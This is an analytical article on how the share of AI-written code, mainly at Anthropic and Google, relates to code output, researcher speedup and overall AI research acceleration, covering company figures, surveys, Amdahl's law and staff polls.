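# Share of code written by AI as a measure of research acceleration

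## What the share of AI-written code measures

The share of AI-written code is the fraction of an organisation's new code that AI systems produce. AI companies publish this figure for their own engineers, and it has risen quickly. Leaders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have put their company's share at 90% or more, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). Because these companies write software to build better AI, many readers take a high share as a sign that AI has begun to speed up AI research.

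If AI writes 90% of a laboratory's code, the laboratory's research could be several times faster, a little faster or no faster at all. It is not necessarily ten times faster just because people now write only a tenth of the code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also calls it unclear how much AI assistance will accelerate AI research and development (R&D). It cites a pilot study in which forecasters estimated an 18% chance that AI progress would soon fit six years of advances, on the scale of 2018 to 2024, into two, even assuming that AI systems already outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

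### How code gets into the codebase

An engineer usually drafts a change on a private copy of the code, runs it and fixes what breaks. When the change looks ready, the engineer opens a pull request (at Google, a changelist), a proposed set of changes for colleagues to inspect. A reviewer reads it and either asks for corrections or approves it. Once it is approved, the engineer merges the change, adding it to the shared codebase that other people build on.

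Plenty of code is never merged into a shared codebase. For example, a researcher may write a script to plot one result and run it only once. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a late 2025 post by the AI safety group Redwood Research, counts code as merged if it enters a codebase that other employees might use or that the company might deploy. The post estimates that AI writes a larger share of Anthropic's code when one-off scripts are included. A company can therefore have two quite different shares, one for merged code and one for all the code its staff found useful. Neither is obviously the right one for judging research, because a throwaway script is sometimes the whole experiment.

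The tools have also changed. In the chatbot period, an engineer asked for a short piece of code and pasted the answer into a text editor. A coding agent is a language model with access to the project's files and a command line, so it can open and edit files itself, run the program, read the error message and try again. The most recent agents work for hours and pass parts of a job to other agents. The engineer describes the task and checks the result, though some of the checking is now automatic too. At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer looks for bugs and security flaws in proposed changes before they merge.

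Code counted as "AI-written" can involve very different amounts of human work. An engineer may spend an hour specifying and correcting a twenty-line change, or approve two thousand lines after a glance. Measured in lines, the larger change counts a hundred times as much.

### The share as a formula

Write A for the amount of AI-written code and H for the amount of human-written code, in whatever unit a company counts (characters, lines or contributions). The share is

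s = A / (A + H)

The share of AI-written code, s, is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how much code a team produces. Suppose a team used to write 100 lines a day by hand. If it adopts a coding agent and its output stays at 100 lines, with the agent writing 90 and people writing 10, then s = 90/100, or 90%. If people instead keep writing their 100 lines and the agent adds 900, then s = 900/1,000, which is also 90%, but the team now produces ten times as much code as before.

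A little algebra isolates the missing piece. Let H₀ be the amount the team wrote by hand before AI tools, when people wrote everything. The code output multiple M is the code an engineer merges now divided by the code an engineer merged then. If the size of the team and the fraction of code that gets merged stay the same, M = (A + H)/H₀, and since people write a fraction 1 − s of the total,

M = (H/H₀) / (1 − s)

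Converting a share into an output multiple M therefore requires knowing H/H₀, the amount of code people write by hand relative to before. For the team whose output stayed the same, H/H₀ is 0.1, so M = 0.1/0.1 = 1. For the team that still types its full 100 lines a day, H/H₀ is 1, so M = 1/0.1 = 10. A team that types 5 lines a day while an agent writes 45 also has a share of 90%, but its output has fallen by half.

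The formula also means that when the share is high, a small error in measuring it produces a large error in the implied output. If people keep writing as much code by hand as before, a share of 80% means total output is five times what it was, 90% means ten times and 95% means twenty times. Measuring 95% when the true share is 90% would therefore double the implied output. Past 95%, the share can rise by less than five points, however much more code the agents write.

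The formula doesn't include hours worked, so a team can have a 90% share whether it gains or loses time. If the team with level output used to spend four hours a day on its 100 lines and now spends one hour on instructions and checking, it has gained three hours. If the agent's mistakes are hard to find and the checking takes five hours, the team has lost one.

### From the share to research speed

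Three other quantities lie between the share of code written by AI and the speed of AI progress, and discussions often confuse them. A hypothetical team illustrates the differences. It used to merge 100 lines of code a day and spend four hours of an eight-hour day on coding. With a coding agent, it merges 150 lines a day, 15 of them typed by hand, and spends two hours on coding, including prompting and checking. That leaves six hours for the rest of its research, up from four.

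| Quantity | Meaning | Value for this team |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI-written code (s) | AI-written code divided by all new code | 90% |
| Code output multiple (M) | Code merged per engineer now, divided by the same quantity before AI coding tools | 1.5 |
| Time saved | Hours the work would have taken without AI, minus the hours it takes | Between 2 h 40 min and 4 h a day |
| Researcher speedup (U) | How many times faster researchers would have to work, at everything, to match what AI help gives them | 1.5 |
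| Overall R&D speedup | How many times faster AI capabilities advance because of AI help, with computing power and other inputs taken into account | About 1.25 |

The 1.5-fold rise in output can be calculated from the 90% share and the number of hand-written lines, which fell from 100 to 15. Relating output to time also requires a record of hours. In a note on Anthropic's figures, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives the relation as M = g × (coding time now / coding time before). Here M is the output multiple and g is the coding speedup, meaning code produced per hour of coding now divided by the same rate before. This team went from 25 lines an hour to 75, so g = 3. It also halved its coding time, so M = 3 × ½ = 1.5. Another team could reach the same 1.5 with no gain per hour by spending 50% more time on coding.

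The table gives a range for time saved because the saving depends on how much code the team would have written without the agent. The 150 lines took two hours with the agent and would have taken six by hand, a saving of four hours. But without the agent the team would have written only its usual 100 lines, and on those the agent saves two hours and forty minutes. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, says of its own estimates that a saving calculated from the output people achieved with AI is an upper bound, because without AI, engineers would build less or build something else.

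Time savings are themselves hard to measure. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to read logs of staff members' sessions with an agent and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI tools. It then compared those estimates with the time people actually spent. The time without AI is the model's guess, since nobody did the tasks that way. A randomised experiment would avoid the guess, but METR (2026) found that its newer one gave an unreliable signal. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and others ran several agents at once, which made the time they reported for any single task hard to trust.

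Calculating researcher speedup from time saved requires knowing what fraction of the job was coding and how people use the hours they get back. The hypothetical team wrote 50% more code and spent 50% more time on everything else, so its research as a whole moved 1.5 times as fast. If it had spent the free hours building dashboards that nobody used, its output multiple would have been higher and its researcher speedup lower. Kwa also distinguishes a twofold speedup, which is like having every researcher work twice as fast, from a gain that is like having twice as many researchers, who would get in each other's way and still have to wait for each other's results.

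The last step accounts for compute, the computing power that laboratories use to train models and run experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats research effort as a mixture of human researchers, compute for experiments and compute for running AI agents. If researchers think of experiments twice as fast but the cluster can run no more of them, progress will not double. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which R&D speed grows roughly as researcher speed to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. With compute unchanged, researchers working 1.5 times as fast make R&D about 1.25 times as fast (1.5 to the power 0.55), the figure in the bottom row of the table. The exponents are a judgement and could be quite wrong. Cunningham and colleagues discuss an attempt to estimate from data how far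 research labour can substitute for experimental compute, and describe it as inconclusive.

Overall speedup can go by other names, which adds to the confusion. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, a projection of how quickly AI might improve once it automates research, uses "AI R&D progress multiplier" for a speedup of this sort. Such a multiplier and a company's share of AI-written code are at opposite ends of the table.

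### Amdahl's law

The step through the researcher's working day has a standard formula, which comes from computing. Amdahl's law is the rule that speeding up one part of a process helps only in proportion to the time that part took. Let β be the coding time share, the fraction of working time that went to coding before AI tools. A piece of research that used to take one unit of time consisted of β units of coding and 1 − β units of everything else. If coding now goes g times faster, the coding part takes β/g and the rest takes as long as ever. Dividing the old time by the new gives

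speedup = 1 / ((1 − β) + β/g)

For the invented team, β = 0.5 and g = 3, and the formula returns 1.5. Other values show how hard the ceiling is:

| Coding speedup (g) | Speedup if β = 0.5 | Speedup if β = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 1.14 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.16 |
| Instant coding | 2.00 | 1.18 |

A researcher who spent half the week coding can at most double in speed, even if AI writes the code instantly. One who spent 15% of the week coding gains at most 18%. A tenfold speedup from coding help alone is possible only if coding took up at least 90% of the week. The speedup therefore depends more on β, the share of the week spent coding before AI help, than on almost anything about the tools, and β can't be inferred from the share of code written by AI.

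Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide AI research into coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Writing and debugging code falls mainly under designing experiments. Researchers also spend time reading, attending meetings, monitoring long training runs and working out what results mean. The paper warns that AI could take over most of these tasks while a single human activity, such as setting the direction of research, still limited the pace of progress. Measures of automation would then be high with no matching acceleration. If AI later took over that last activity, progress might jump while the measures barely moved.

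In Amdahl's law, the speedup g has to cover all the time spent on code, including checking it. If a tool drafts a function in seconds but the function takes forty minutes to review, those forty minutes count. Anthropic reports that human review became a bottleneck as engineers pushed more code. The formula above also leaves out any help AI gives with work other than code. If the other half of the week went 1.3 times faster as well, the ceiling at β = 0.5 would rise from 2 to 2.6.

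The most contestable condition is that research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If it does, as Kwa points out, code output can rise by no more than a factor of 1/(1 − β), which is two for people who spent half their time coding. A team that merges ten times as much code as before may have spent far more than half its time coding. Alternatively, its researchers may have found ways to replace other work with easily produced code, for instance by trying twenty variants where they once reasoned their way to one, in which case the limit above is too low. Or much of the new code may contribute little to research. Much of the disagreement about code figures is about which of these explanations is right.

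### Three views of the evidence

Anthropic takes the rising share, together with rising output per engineer, as evidence that AI is already accelerating AI development, though it grants that counting lines overstates the gain. Redwood Research is much more doubtful about the share. It argues that nobody knows how to convert the share into a speedup for engineers, and that AI makes low-value code so easy to produce that the share can rise a lot while useful output rises only slightly. It still thinks the share of merged code has some predictive value and may be worth tracking. Kwa uses the code output multiple instead of the share. He thinks an economic model can turn that multiple into an estimate of researcher speedup, provided that a line of code today is worth about as much as a line was before AI. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with him.

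## Company figures, and what each one counts

Each company decides for itself what counts as AI-written code, and most give only a percentage. Google has published the formula behind one of its figures, and Anthropic has explained one of its own in a footnote. Most of the other figures come from earnings calls, interviews and social media. Even two figures that the same company published a few months apart may measure different things.

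### Google's formula

Google's early figures describe autocomplete. As an engineer types, a model suggests how the code might continue, and the engineer accepts or ignores the suggestion. *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* (Tabachnyk and Nikolov, 2022) reported that single-line suggestions supplied 2.6% of code, measured in characters, among more than 10,000 Google developers working in eight programming languages. Longer suggestions, which more than 5,000 developers were using, supplied 0.6%. The average accepted single-line suggestion was 21 characters long, so AI was mostly finishing lines that people had begun.

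By June 2024 Google's figure had reached 50%. Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, give the formula:

share = accepted AI characters / (accepted AI characters + typed characters)

The formula leaves out text that engineers copy and paste. It also counts a character when the engineer accepts it, and does not subtract it if the engineer later deletes it or a reviewer rejects the change.

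In October 2024, less than five months later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of all new code at the company (McKenna, 2024, *Over 25% of Google's code is now written by AI*). That is about half the earlier figure, but both could be right if they have different denominators. Suppose an engineer accepts 300 characters of suggestions, types another 300 and pastes in 600 from elsewhere. Google's formula leaves out the pasted characters and gives 300/600, or 50%, but AI supplied only 25% of all 1,200 new characters.

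Pichai gave no formula for his figure, so this is only a possible explanation. Pasted text would have to make up about half of all new characters to explain the gap by itself, which seems like a lot. Some of the difference could come from other code. The formula covers what engineers type or accept in their editors, whereas "all new code" might include files that ordinary programs generate and edits that automated tools make across the codebase.

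Google also gave no formula for its later figures. In August 2025, *14 ways Googlers use AI to work smarter* (Fitzpatrick, 2025) reported that AI "helps generate" 30% of new code and estimated a 10% gain in engineering velocity. *Cloud Next ‘26* (Pichai, 2026) put the share at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, and added that engineers approve the code. Better coding agents may explain all of the rise from 30% to 50% in only a few months, but code that AI "helps generate" could also be a different category from code that AI generates.

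Pichai's three figures (over 25%, 50% and 75%) use similar wording, so they are probably the best guide to the trend at Google. A chart of all these numbers would show AI's share falling from 50% in mid-2024 to about a quarter that autumn, then climbing back to 50% a year later.

### Anthropic's merged lines

Anthropic reports that Claude's share of the company's merged code was more than 80% in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a research preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. A footnote defines the 80% figure as the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude.

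The footnote also gives three reasons why this figure is lower than the leaders' "90% or more". The leaders' figure includes scripts and experimental code, much of which never reaches production. The company's system for tracing lines to Claude misses some of what Claude wrote. The lines it does not attribute to Claude also include auto-generated code, which no person typed either.

An invented example shows how much these details can matter. Of 1,000 merged lines, the tracing system attributes 820 to Claude and misses another 30 that Claude wrote. Ordinary programs generate 100, and people type the remaining 50. The measured share is 82%. Adding the missed lines raises it to 85%, and leaving out the auto-generated ones raises it to 94% (850 of 900). None of these shares includes scripts. When the measured share is just over 80%, people may therefore have typed much less than the remaining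 20%.

The starting point for Anthropic's figure is also uncertain. In October 2024, Google claimed that AI wrote more than a quarter of its code, while Anthropic put its own share in the low single digits. Anthropic's engineers were already pasting in code from chatbots then, but Anthropic does not say whether its system could recognise that code as Claude's. If it couldn't, part of the measured rise since then comes from a switch to agents, whose work is easier to trace.

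Reports often use the leaders' estimate. The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, uses it, although the article also gives the measured figure of more than 80%. Anthropic's own staff have also given different figures. In January 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, put the company's share at "pretty much 100%", while a spokesperson said 70% to 90% (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*).

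The newest figure comes from Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares to the public, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic filed it on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. The Indian newspaper Business Standard reports that the amended version puts Claude's share of contributions to the codebase in September 2026 at more than 90%.

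The news site Infobae reports that the prospectus does not define "contribution", so it could mean a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. If Claude makes nine changes of 20 lines each and an engineer makes one of 820 lines, Claude has made 90% of the changes but written 18% of the lines. The increase from "over 80%" in May to "over 90%" in September may therefore reflect a real rise, a change of unit or both. Infobae also reports that, according to the prospectus, the company calculates several of its operating metrics from internal data and no third party has independently verified them.

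### Other companies

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that AI was generating about 30% of the company's code, according to Nolan. Thubron, in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written*, puts the share at 20% to 30% of the code inside Microsoft's repositories and some of its projects. Taken literally, that means the accumulated codebase, where AI's share rises much more slowly than it does in new code. If a codebase holds ten years of code, with the same amount written each year, and AI wrote everything in the latest year, AI's share of the total is only 10%. Microsoft has been writing software for decades, so Nadella was more likely describing new code or particular projects.

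Snap claims that AI generates more than 65% of its new code. The financial company Chime says the AI-assisted share of the code it ships rose from 29% to 84% in four months. Thubron, who collected these claims, warns that they are not always comparable, because some refer to new code and others to shipped code or AI-assisted work. They are also weak evidence about AI research, which is not the main business of either company. Nolan quotes an OpenAI researcher who posts under the name Roon and says that AI does 100% of their coding, but this figure covers one person rather than the whole company.

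| Date | Company | Share | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Google | 2.6% | Characters from single-line suggestions; over 10,000 developers | Tabachnyk and Nikolov |
| June 2024 | Google | 50% | Accepted AI characters out of accepted plus typed characters; no pasted text | Chandra and Tabachnyk |
| October 2024 | Google | Over 25% | All new code; unit not disclosed | McKenna |
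| August 2025 | Google | 30% | New code that AI "helps generate"; unit not disclosed | Fitzpatrick |
| Autumn 2025 | Google | 50% | All new code; unit not disclosed | Pichai |
| April 2026 | Google | 75% | All new code, with engineers' approval; unit not disclosed | Pichai |
| Before February 2025 | Anthropic | Low single digits | Merged code | Anthropic |
| October 2025 | Anthropic (outside estimate) | About 50% | Merged lines | Redwood Research |
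| January 2026 | Anthropic | 70–90% | Company-wide code; unit not disclosed | Nolan |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Over 80% | Lines merged to production and attributed to Claude | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Over 90% | Contributions to the codebase; "contribution" not defined | Business Standard |
| April 2025 | Microsoft | About 30% | Company code; unit not disclosed | Nolan |
| 2026 | Snap | Over 65% | New code; unit not disclosed | Thubron |

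### The forecast of 90%

The outside estimate in the table comes from a dispute over a prediction. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he expected AI to be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that it might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted. He did not say whether he meant Anthropic's code or everyone's.

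Six months later, in September, Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. That same month, an Anthropic coder claimed that the company was creating 20 times more code than a few months earlier and that Claude wrote 95% of it, according to Semafor's *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025). The claimed increase is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's later data, which show that merged code per engineer in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times its 2024 level. The coder may have been counting drafts and scripts.

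In October Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei replied that this was true on many teams, but "not uniformly".

Ryan Greenblatt challenged the claim that month in the Redwood Research post. He estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged lines across Anthropic, and that only a minority of teams were near 90%. He thought the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if the count included all code that was at all useful, including scripts run only once. So the two men could have disagreed mainly about what to count. But Greenblatt argued that most people take "90% of the code" to mean something close to merged lines.

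Greenblatt also said that a fair count should exclude code that models write during reinforcement learning, when they attempt many tasks and learn from their scores. It should also exclude code that is really synthetic training data. Without these exclusions, an AI laboratory could reach a share near 100% while its engineers still typed all their own code. He would include extra code that people wouldn't otherwise have bothered to write, as long as it is the sort of thing employees make, such as a web page for viewing experiment results.

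Greenblatt relied on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic staff, so his 50% figure is an informed guess. Anthropic's later figures support his side of the argument but do not settle it. In May 2026, fourteen months after the forecast, the company's measured AI share of merged lines was still only "more than 80%", on a count that it calls conservative. Greenblatt had expected a reasonable version of the 90% mark to be reached nine to fifteen months after the forecast, between December 2025 and June 2026.

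### Eight times the code, then forty-five

Anthropic has also published figures for the code output multiple, which can't be calculated from the share alone. It reports that in the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The introduction to the same essay also gives a multiple of eight, but compares today's output with the average for 2021 to 2025.

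The two baselines, 2024 output and the 2021 to 2025 average, should give different results. Anthropic says merged lines per engineer stayed level from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, so the five-year average must be higher than the 2024 level. If output in 2025 averaged twice the earlier level, for example, a simple average of the five years would be 1.2 times the 2024 level. Output at eight times the 2024 level would then be only about 6.7 times the five-year average. The 2024 baseline is better for judging coding agents because it ends before Claude Code's release.

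The multiple can also be used to check the share. Rearranging the formula from the previous section gives H/H₀ = M × (1 − s), where H/H₀ is the amount of code people write by hand now relative to before. With M = 8 and s = 80%, the result is 1.6. If people had typed every line that Anthropic did not attribute to Claude, each engineer would have been typing 60% more code by hand than in 2024, when people still typed nearly all of it. That is implausible, because engineers at the company mostly direct and review Claude's work. Either the true share was well above 80%, or much of the remainder was auto-generated, and Anthropic's footnote suggests that both are partly true. The share would have to be 87.5% for the amount of hand-typed code to have stayed the same.

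Business Standard reports that the amended prospectus puts the average daily volume of code contributed per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 at more than 45 times the 2024 average. A rise from 8 times to 45 times would mean that output per engineer grew more than fivefold in a single quarter, after taking over a year to grow eightfold.

Growth that fast is possible. Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, according to the same report. But that figure measures how much the company ran Claude, not how much of the resulting code anyone kept.

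The two multiples may also count different things. The earlier one counts merged lines, while the later one counts code "contributed" to the codebase, a term its source does not define. If the later count includes changes still awaiting review, or large files that agents generated automatically, that alone would make it higher. The same check on the prospectus's figures gives 45 × (1 − 0.9) = 4.5, so each engineer would be contributing 4.5 times as much code without Claude as in 2024. Unless Claude's share was far above 90%, the prospectus probably measures that share and the volume of code in different units.

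A typical engineer's output can also differ from the average. For example, ten engineers might each have merged 100 lines a day in 2024. If nine now merge 800 and the tenth, who runs a large group of agents, merges 37,800, the median has risen eightfold and the mean 45-fold. Anthropic's essay refers to "the typical engineer" in one place and to engineers "on average" in another, so it is unclear whether its eightfold figure is a median or a mean. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* attributes the 45-fold rise to "the average Anthropic engineer", which readers could easily take to mean that most engineers there now produce 45 times as much.

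Output per engineer has grown several times over since 2024 by either measure. Anthropic has not published figures for the second and third quarters under the same definition, so we can't tell how much of the jump between them was real.

### Surveys of developers

Estimates for the wider software industry come mostly from surveys. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) compares two of them with Google's figure. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, asked technology professionals what share of the code they committed or contributed in 2025 was "generated or significantly assisted" by AI. The 979 answers averaged 42%. The survey included only people who had used AI at work during the previous year, so it left out developers who would have answered zero. Its wording also counts code that a person wrote with a lot of help from AI.

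An average of personal estimates can also differ from the share of code, even if every estimate is accurate. Suppose one developer writes 900 lines, 90% of them with AI, and another writes 100 lines, 10% of them with AI. Their average answer is 50%, but AI had a part in 820 of the 1,000 lines, or 82%. If heavy users of AI produce more code than their colleagues, a survey like Sonar's will understate the share. Excluding non-users raises the survey's figure, and the results don't show which effect is larger.

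Managers give higher figures. Hanover Research surveyed 200 US technology decision-makers for New Relic, which sells software-monitoring tools. Of these, 67% put AI's share of their organisation's weekly code between 51% and 75%. They were estimating other people's work, and they came from larger companies that already used AI for software engineering. The question also included code that AI had "significantly refactored", meaning existing code that it had reorganised. A study in *Science* examined Python functions on GitHub and found that AI had written about 29% of those from the United States, according to Nolan.

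EconoTimes cautions against averaging the company and survey percentages into an industry-wide share, since they cover different groups and use different definitions. Comparing them directly is risky for the same reason. For example, Google's 75% for April 2026 and Sonar's 42% for 2025 do not show that AI writes nearly twice the share of code at Google as elsewhere. Part of the gap is due to the different dates, since Sonar's respondents expected their average to reach 55% in 2026 and 65% in 2027.

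## The case that the rising share shows AI research speeding up

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark make the fullest argument that AI is already accelerating AI research in *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published on 4 June 2026. Clark co-founded the company. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time (Fortune, 2026), so it had a reason to want investors to believe its research was speeding up. But Favaro and Clark present the trend partly as a warning, and argue that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing AI development.

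The argument starts with code output at Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the merged code and output per engineer is about eight times its 2024 level. Output had been flat for four years before it began to rise, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it. It rose faster in 2026, when models could work on their own for longer.

Favaro and Clark divide the work of building a frontier model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run and interpreting the results). Big ideas such as the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Claude is good at this work, so automating it should speed up progress even if people still choose the direction.

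Clark (2026) made a longer version of this argument a month earlier in *Automating AI Research*. He added that a lot of research consists of rerunning existing experiments with different settings, which AI can also do. He thought AI could already automate most, and perhaps all, of AI engineering, but was unsure how much of research it could automate. In his view, AI can't yet invent radical new ideas and would advance the field more slowly without them.

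The possible speedup depends on how much of the work is choosing a direction. Favaro and Clark call this share a "single-digit fraction". If choosing a direction took 9% of researchers' time and AI did everything else instantly, research could go at most about 11 times faster, by Amdahl's law. If choosing and interpreting experiments took 40% of the time, the limit would be 2.5 times. Favaro and Clark give no measurement of the fraction, so their estimate rests mostly on their knowledge of the field.

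### What the share contributes

Output can stay level even when AI writes a high share of the code, so the case for a speedup has to come from output per engineer and other evidence. But the share helps explain why output rose. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024, nearly all typed by hand, and now merges 800. With a share of 80%, Claude wrote 640 of those lines, equal to about nine-tenths of the 700-line increase. If Claude's share had stayed at a few percent, better hiring or a push to ship products would be a more natural explanation. Longer hours could still account for part of the rise, because an engineer who works later also gets more code out of Claude.

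The timing also supports Anthropic's explanation, since output turned upward when the tools changed. The company says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write, which removes one reason to pad the code. But this evidence comes from one company, and much else changed there over the same period. Business Standard reports that Anthropic's headcount grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. Some of the new code also went into products such as the claude.ai chatbot and may have had little to do with research.

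Anthropic says the eightfold growth in lines of code "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines measure quantity rather than quality. It still takes the growth as a sign of acceleration.

The share is more convincing as evidence of automation. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists Anthropic's rising share among the signs that AI is taking over AI research tasks, but cautions that success on benchmarks does not always make people more productive. Merged code, unlike a benchmark score, is at least work that a company decided to keep.

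### The staff poll

Anthropic's most direct evidence about speed is a poll from March 2026. The company asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, compared with what they would produce without any AI models. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude extra work that people do only because AI makes it easy. The median answer was about four times as much.

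Anthropic expects the true gain was "somewhat lower". It says many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition, and METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

It is also unclear what a fourfold gain means. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt considers the most literal reading, a researcher speedup of 4, in which AI help is worth as much as having every employee do everything four times as fast. He thinks this is very unlikely and guesses, with low confidence, that the real speedup was about 1.55. The two numbers could describe the same person. A researcher who used to spend half the week coding, and now codes four times as fast, finishes the same week's work only 1.6 times as fast. If people answered the poll with their coding in mind, their answers would be much higher than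 their research speedup.

By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, a researcher speedup of 4 with no extra compute would make R&D about 2.15 times as fast, and a speedup of 1.55 would make it about 1.27 times as fast. Anthropic doesn't seem to have taken the fourfold figure literally either. Greenblatt quotes Anthropic's estimate in the Mythos Preview system card that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift the company was observing.

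The trend in these reports may be more informative than the size of the gains. In an August 2025 survey, Anthropic staff said they used Claude in 60% of their work and were 50% more productive with it. Seven months later the median answer was a fourfold gain, although the questions were different and the later poll covered only research teams. Cunningham and colleagues compare the fourfold figure with a METR survey of technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. They find the size of the gains hard to interpret but the upward trend clear.

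Self-reported gains would still show the trend correctly if people always exaggerated by the same factor, but that factor may change. METR (2026) found that its own staff reported smaller gains from AI than any other group it surveyed, and suspects this is because they were aware of earlier evidence that people overestimate how much AI helps. Answers therefore seem to depend partly on what people have heard about AI, so excitement about a powerful new model could raise the gains they report.

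### Success rates, a timed task and 800 fixes

Anthropic also tracks how often Claude finishes a job without help. A Claude model judges coding sessions and counts a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user asked and needed no correction. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster, and in about two hours Claude traced the crashes to one debugging setting and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this work would normally take two to three days.

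A rise from 26% to 76% is large, but the mix of tasks was not held fixed. Engineers may have learned which problems Claude handles well, which would raise the rate even if the model did not improve. Or they may have given it harder problems over time, in which case the rate understates the improvement. The judge could also count a session as a success if the user missed a mistake.

Another of Anthropic's tests uses the same task for every model. Claude receives code that trains a small language model on ordinary processors, and has to make it as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Clark, Claude Opus 4 made the code 2.9 times as fast on average in May 2025. Opus 4.5 reached 16.5 times that November, Opus 4.6 reached 30 times in February 2026, and Mythos Preview reached 52 times in April. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make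 the code four times as fast.

Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold result as a speedup of real training, because it depends on how much the starting code can be improved. A laboratory's production code has usually been optimized already. The task is also easy to score, since the program passes or fails the checks and a timer measures its speed.

Results are weaker on a task closer to making a useful model. Clark describes PostTrainBench, in which AI agents take small open models and train them further to raise their benchmark scores. As of April 2026, the best agents scored 25% to 28%, about half the 51% scored by versions of those models that human researchers had trained. In the same month, Claude was far ahead of a skilled person's few hours of work on another part of AI development.

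The 800 fixes are harder to convert into time saved. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in an API (an interface that lets programs use a service) by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Favaro and Clark give it as an example of work that wouldn't have happened without Claude, so Anthropic gained a more reliable service rather than saving four years. The added reliability could be worth more or less than four years of an engineer's work, and the fixes add the same number of lines to the company's code output either way.

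### Choosing the next step

In all of these examples, people chose the goal. Favaro and Clark also look for signs that Claude is getting better at the judgement that research needs. In one project, Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, which is whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between how well the weak supervisor did alone and how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute.

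The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

A second test concerns smaller decisions. Anthropic took sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate an open-ended problem, such as why a model scored poorly on a benchmark. In each session, it found a moment when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

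Across these 129 moments, Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time. Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026.

These percentages do not mean that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human choice had room for improvement, so a merely sensible suggestion would often win. In the same test on 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

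A rough calculation shows how much the selection matters. Suppose a fraction d of research decisions are detours and the rest are strong moves. Using the two results together, the model would win

0.64d + 0.20(1 − d)

of all comparisons. If one decision in ten is a detour, that comes to 24%. The model would win more than half only if over two-thirds of the researchers' decisions were detours. Real decisions don't divide so neatly, and Anthropic gives the 20% for its models in general, without a separate figure for Mythos Preview. Some of the model's losses may also have been suggestions about as good as the researcher's. Still, the 64% says very little about an ordinary moment in research.

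The improvement between models is better evidence, because both faced the same detours and so both benefited from the low bar. The size of the improvement is uncertain, though. The 13-point gain amounts to about 17 moments, and with a sample this small each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points. The second set of moments is also some evidence that the judge didn't simply prefer Claude's suggestions, since the models should then have done well there too.

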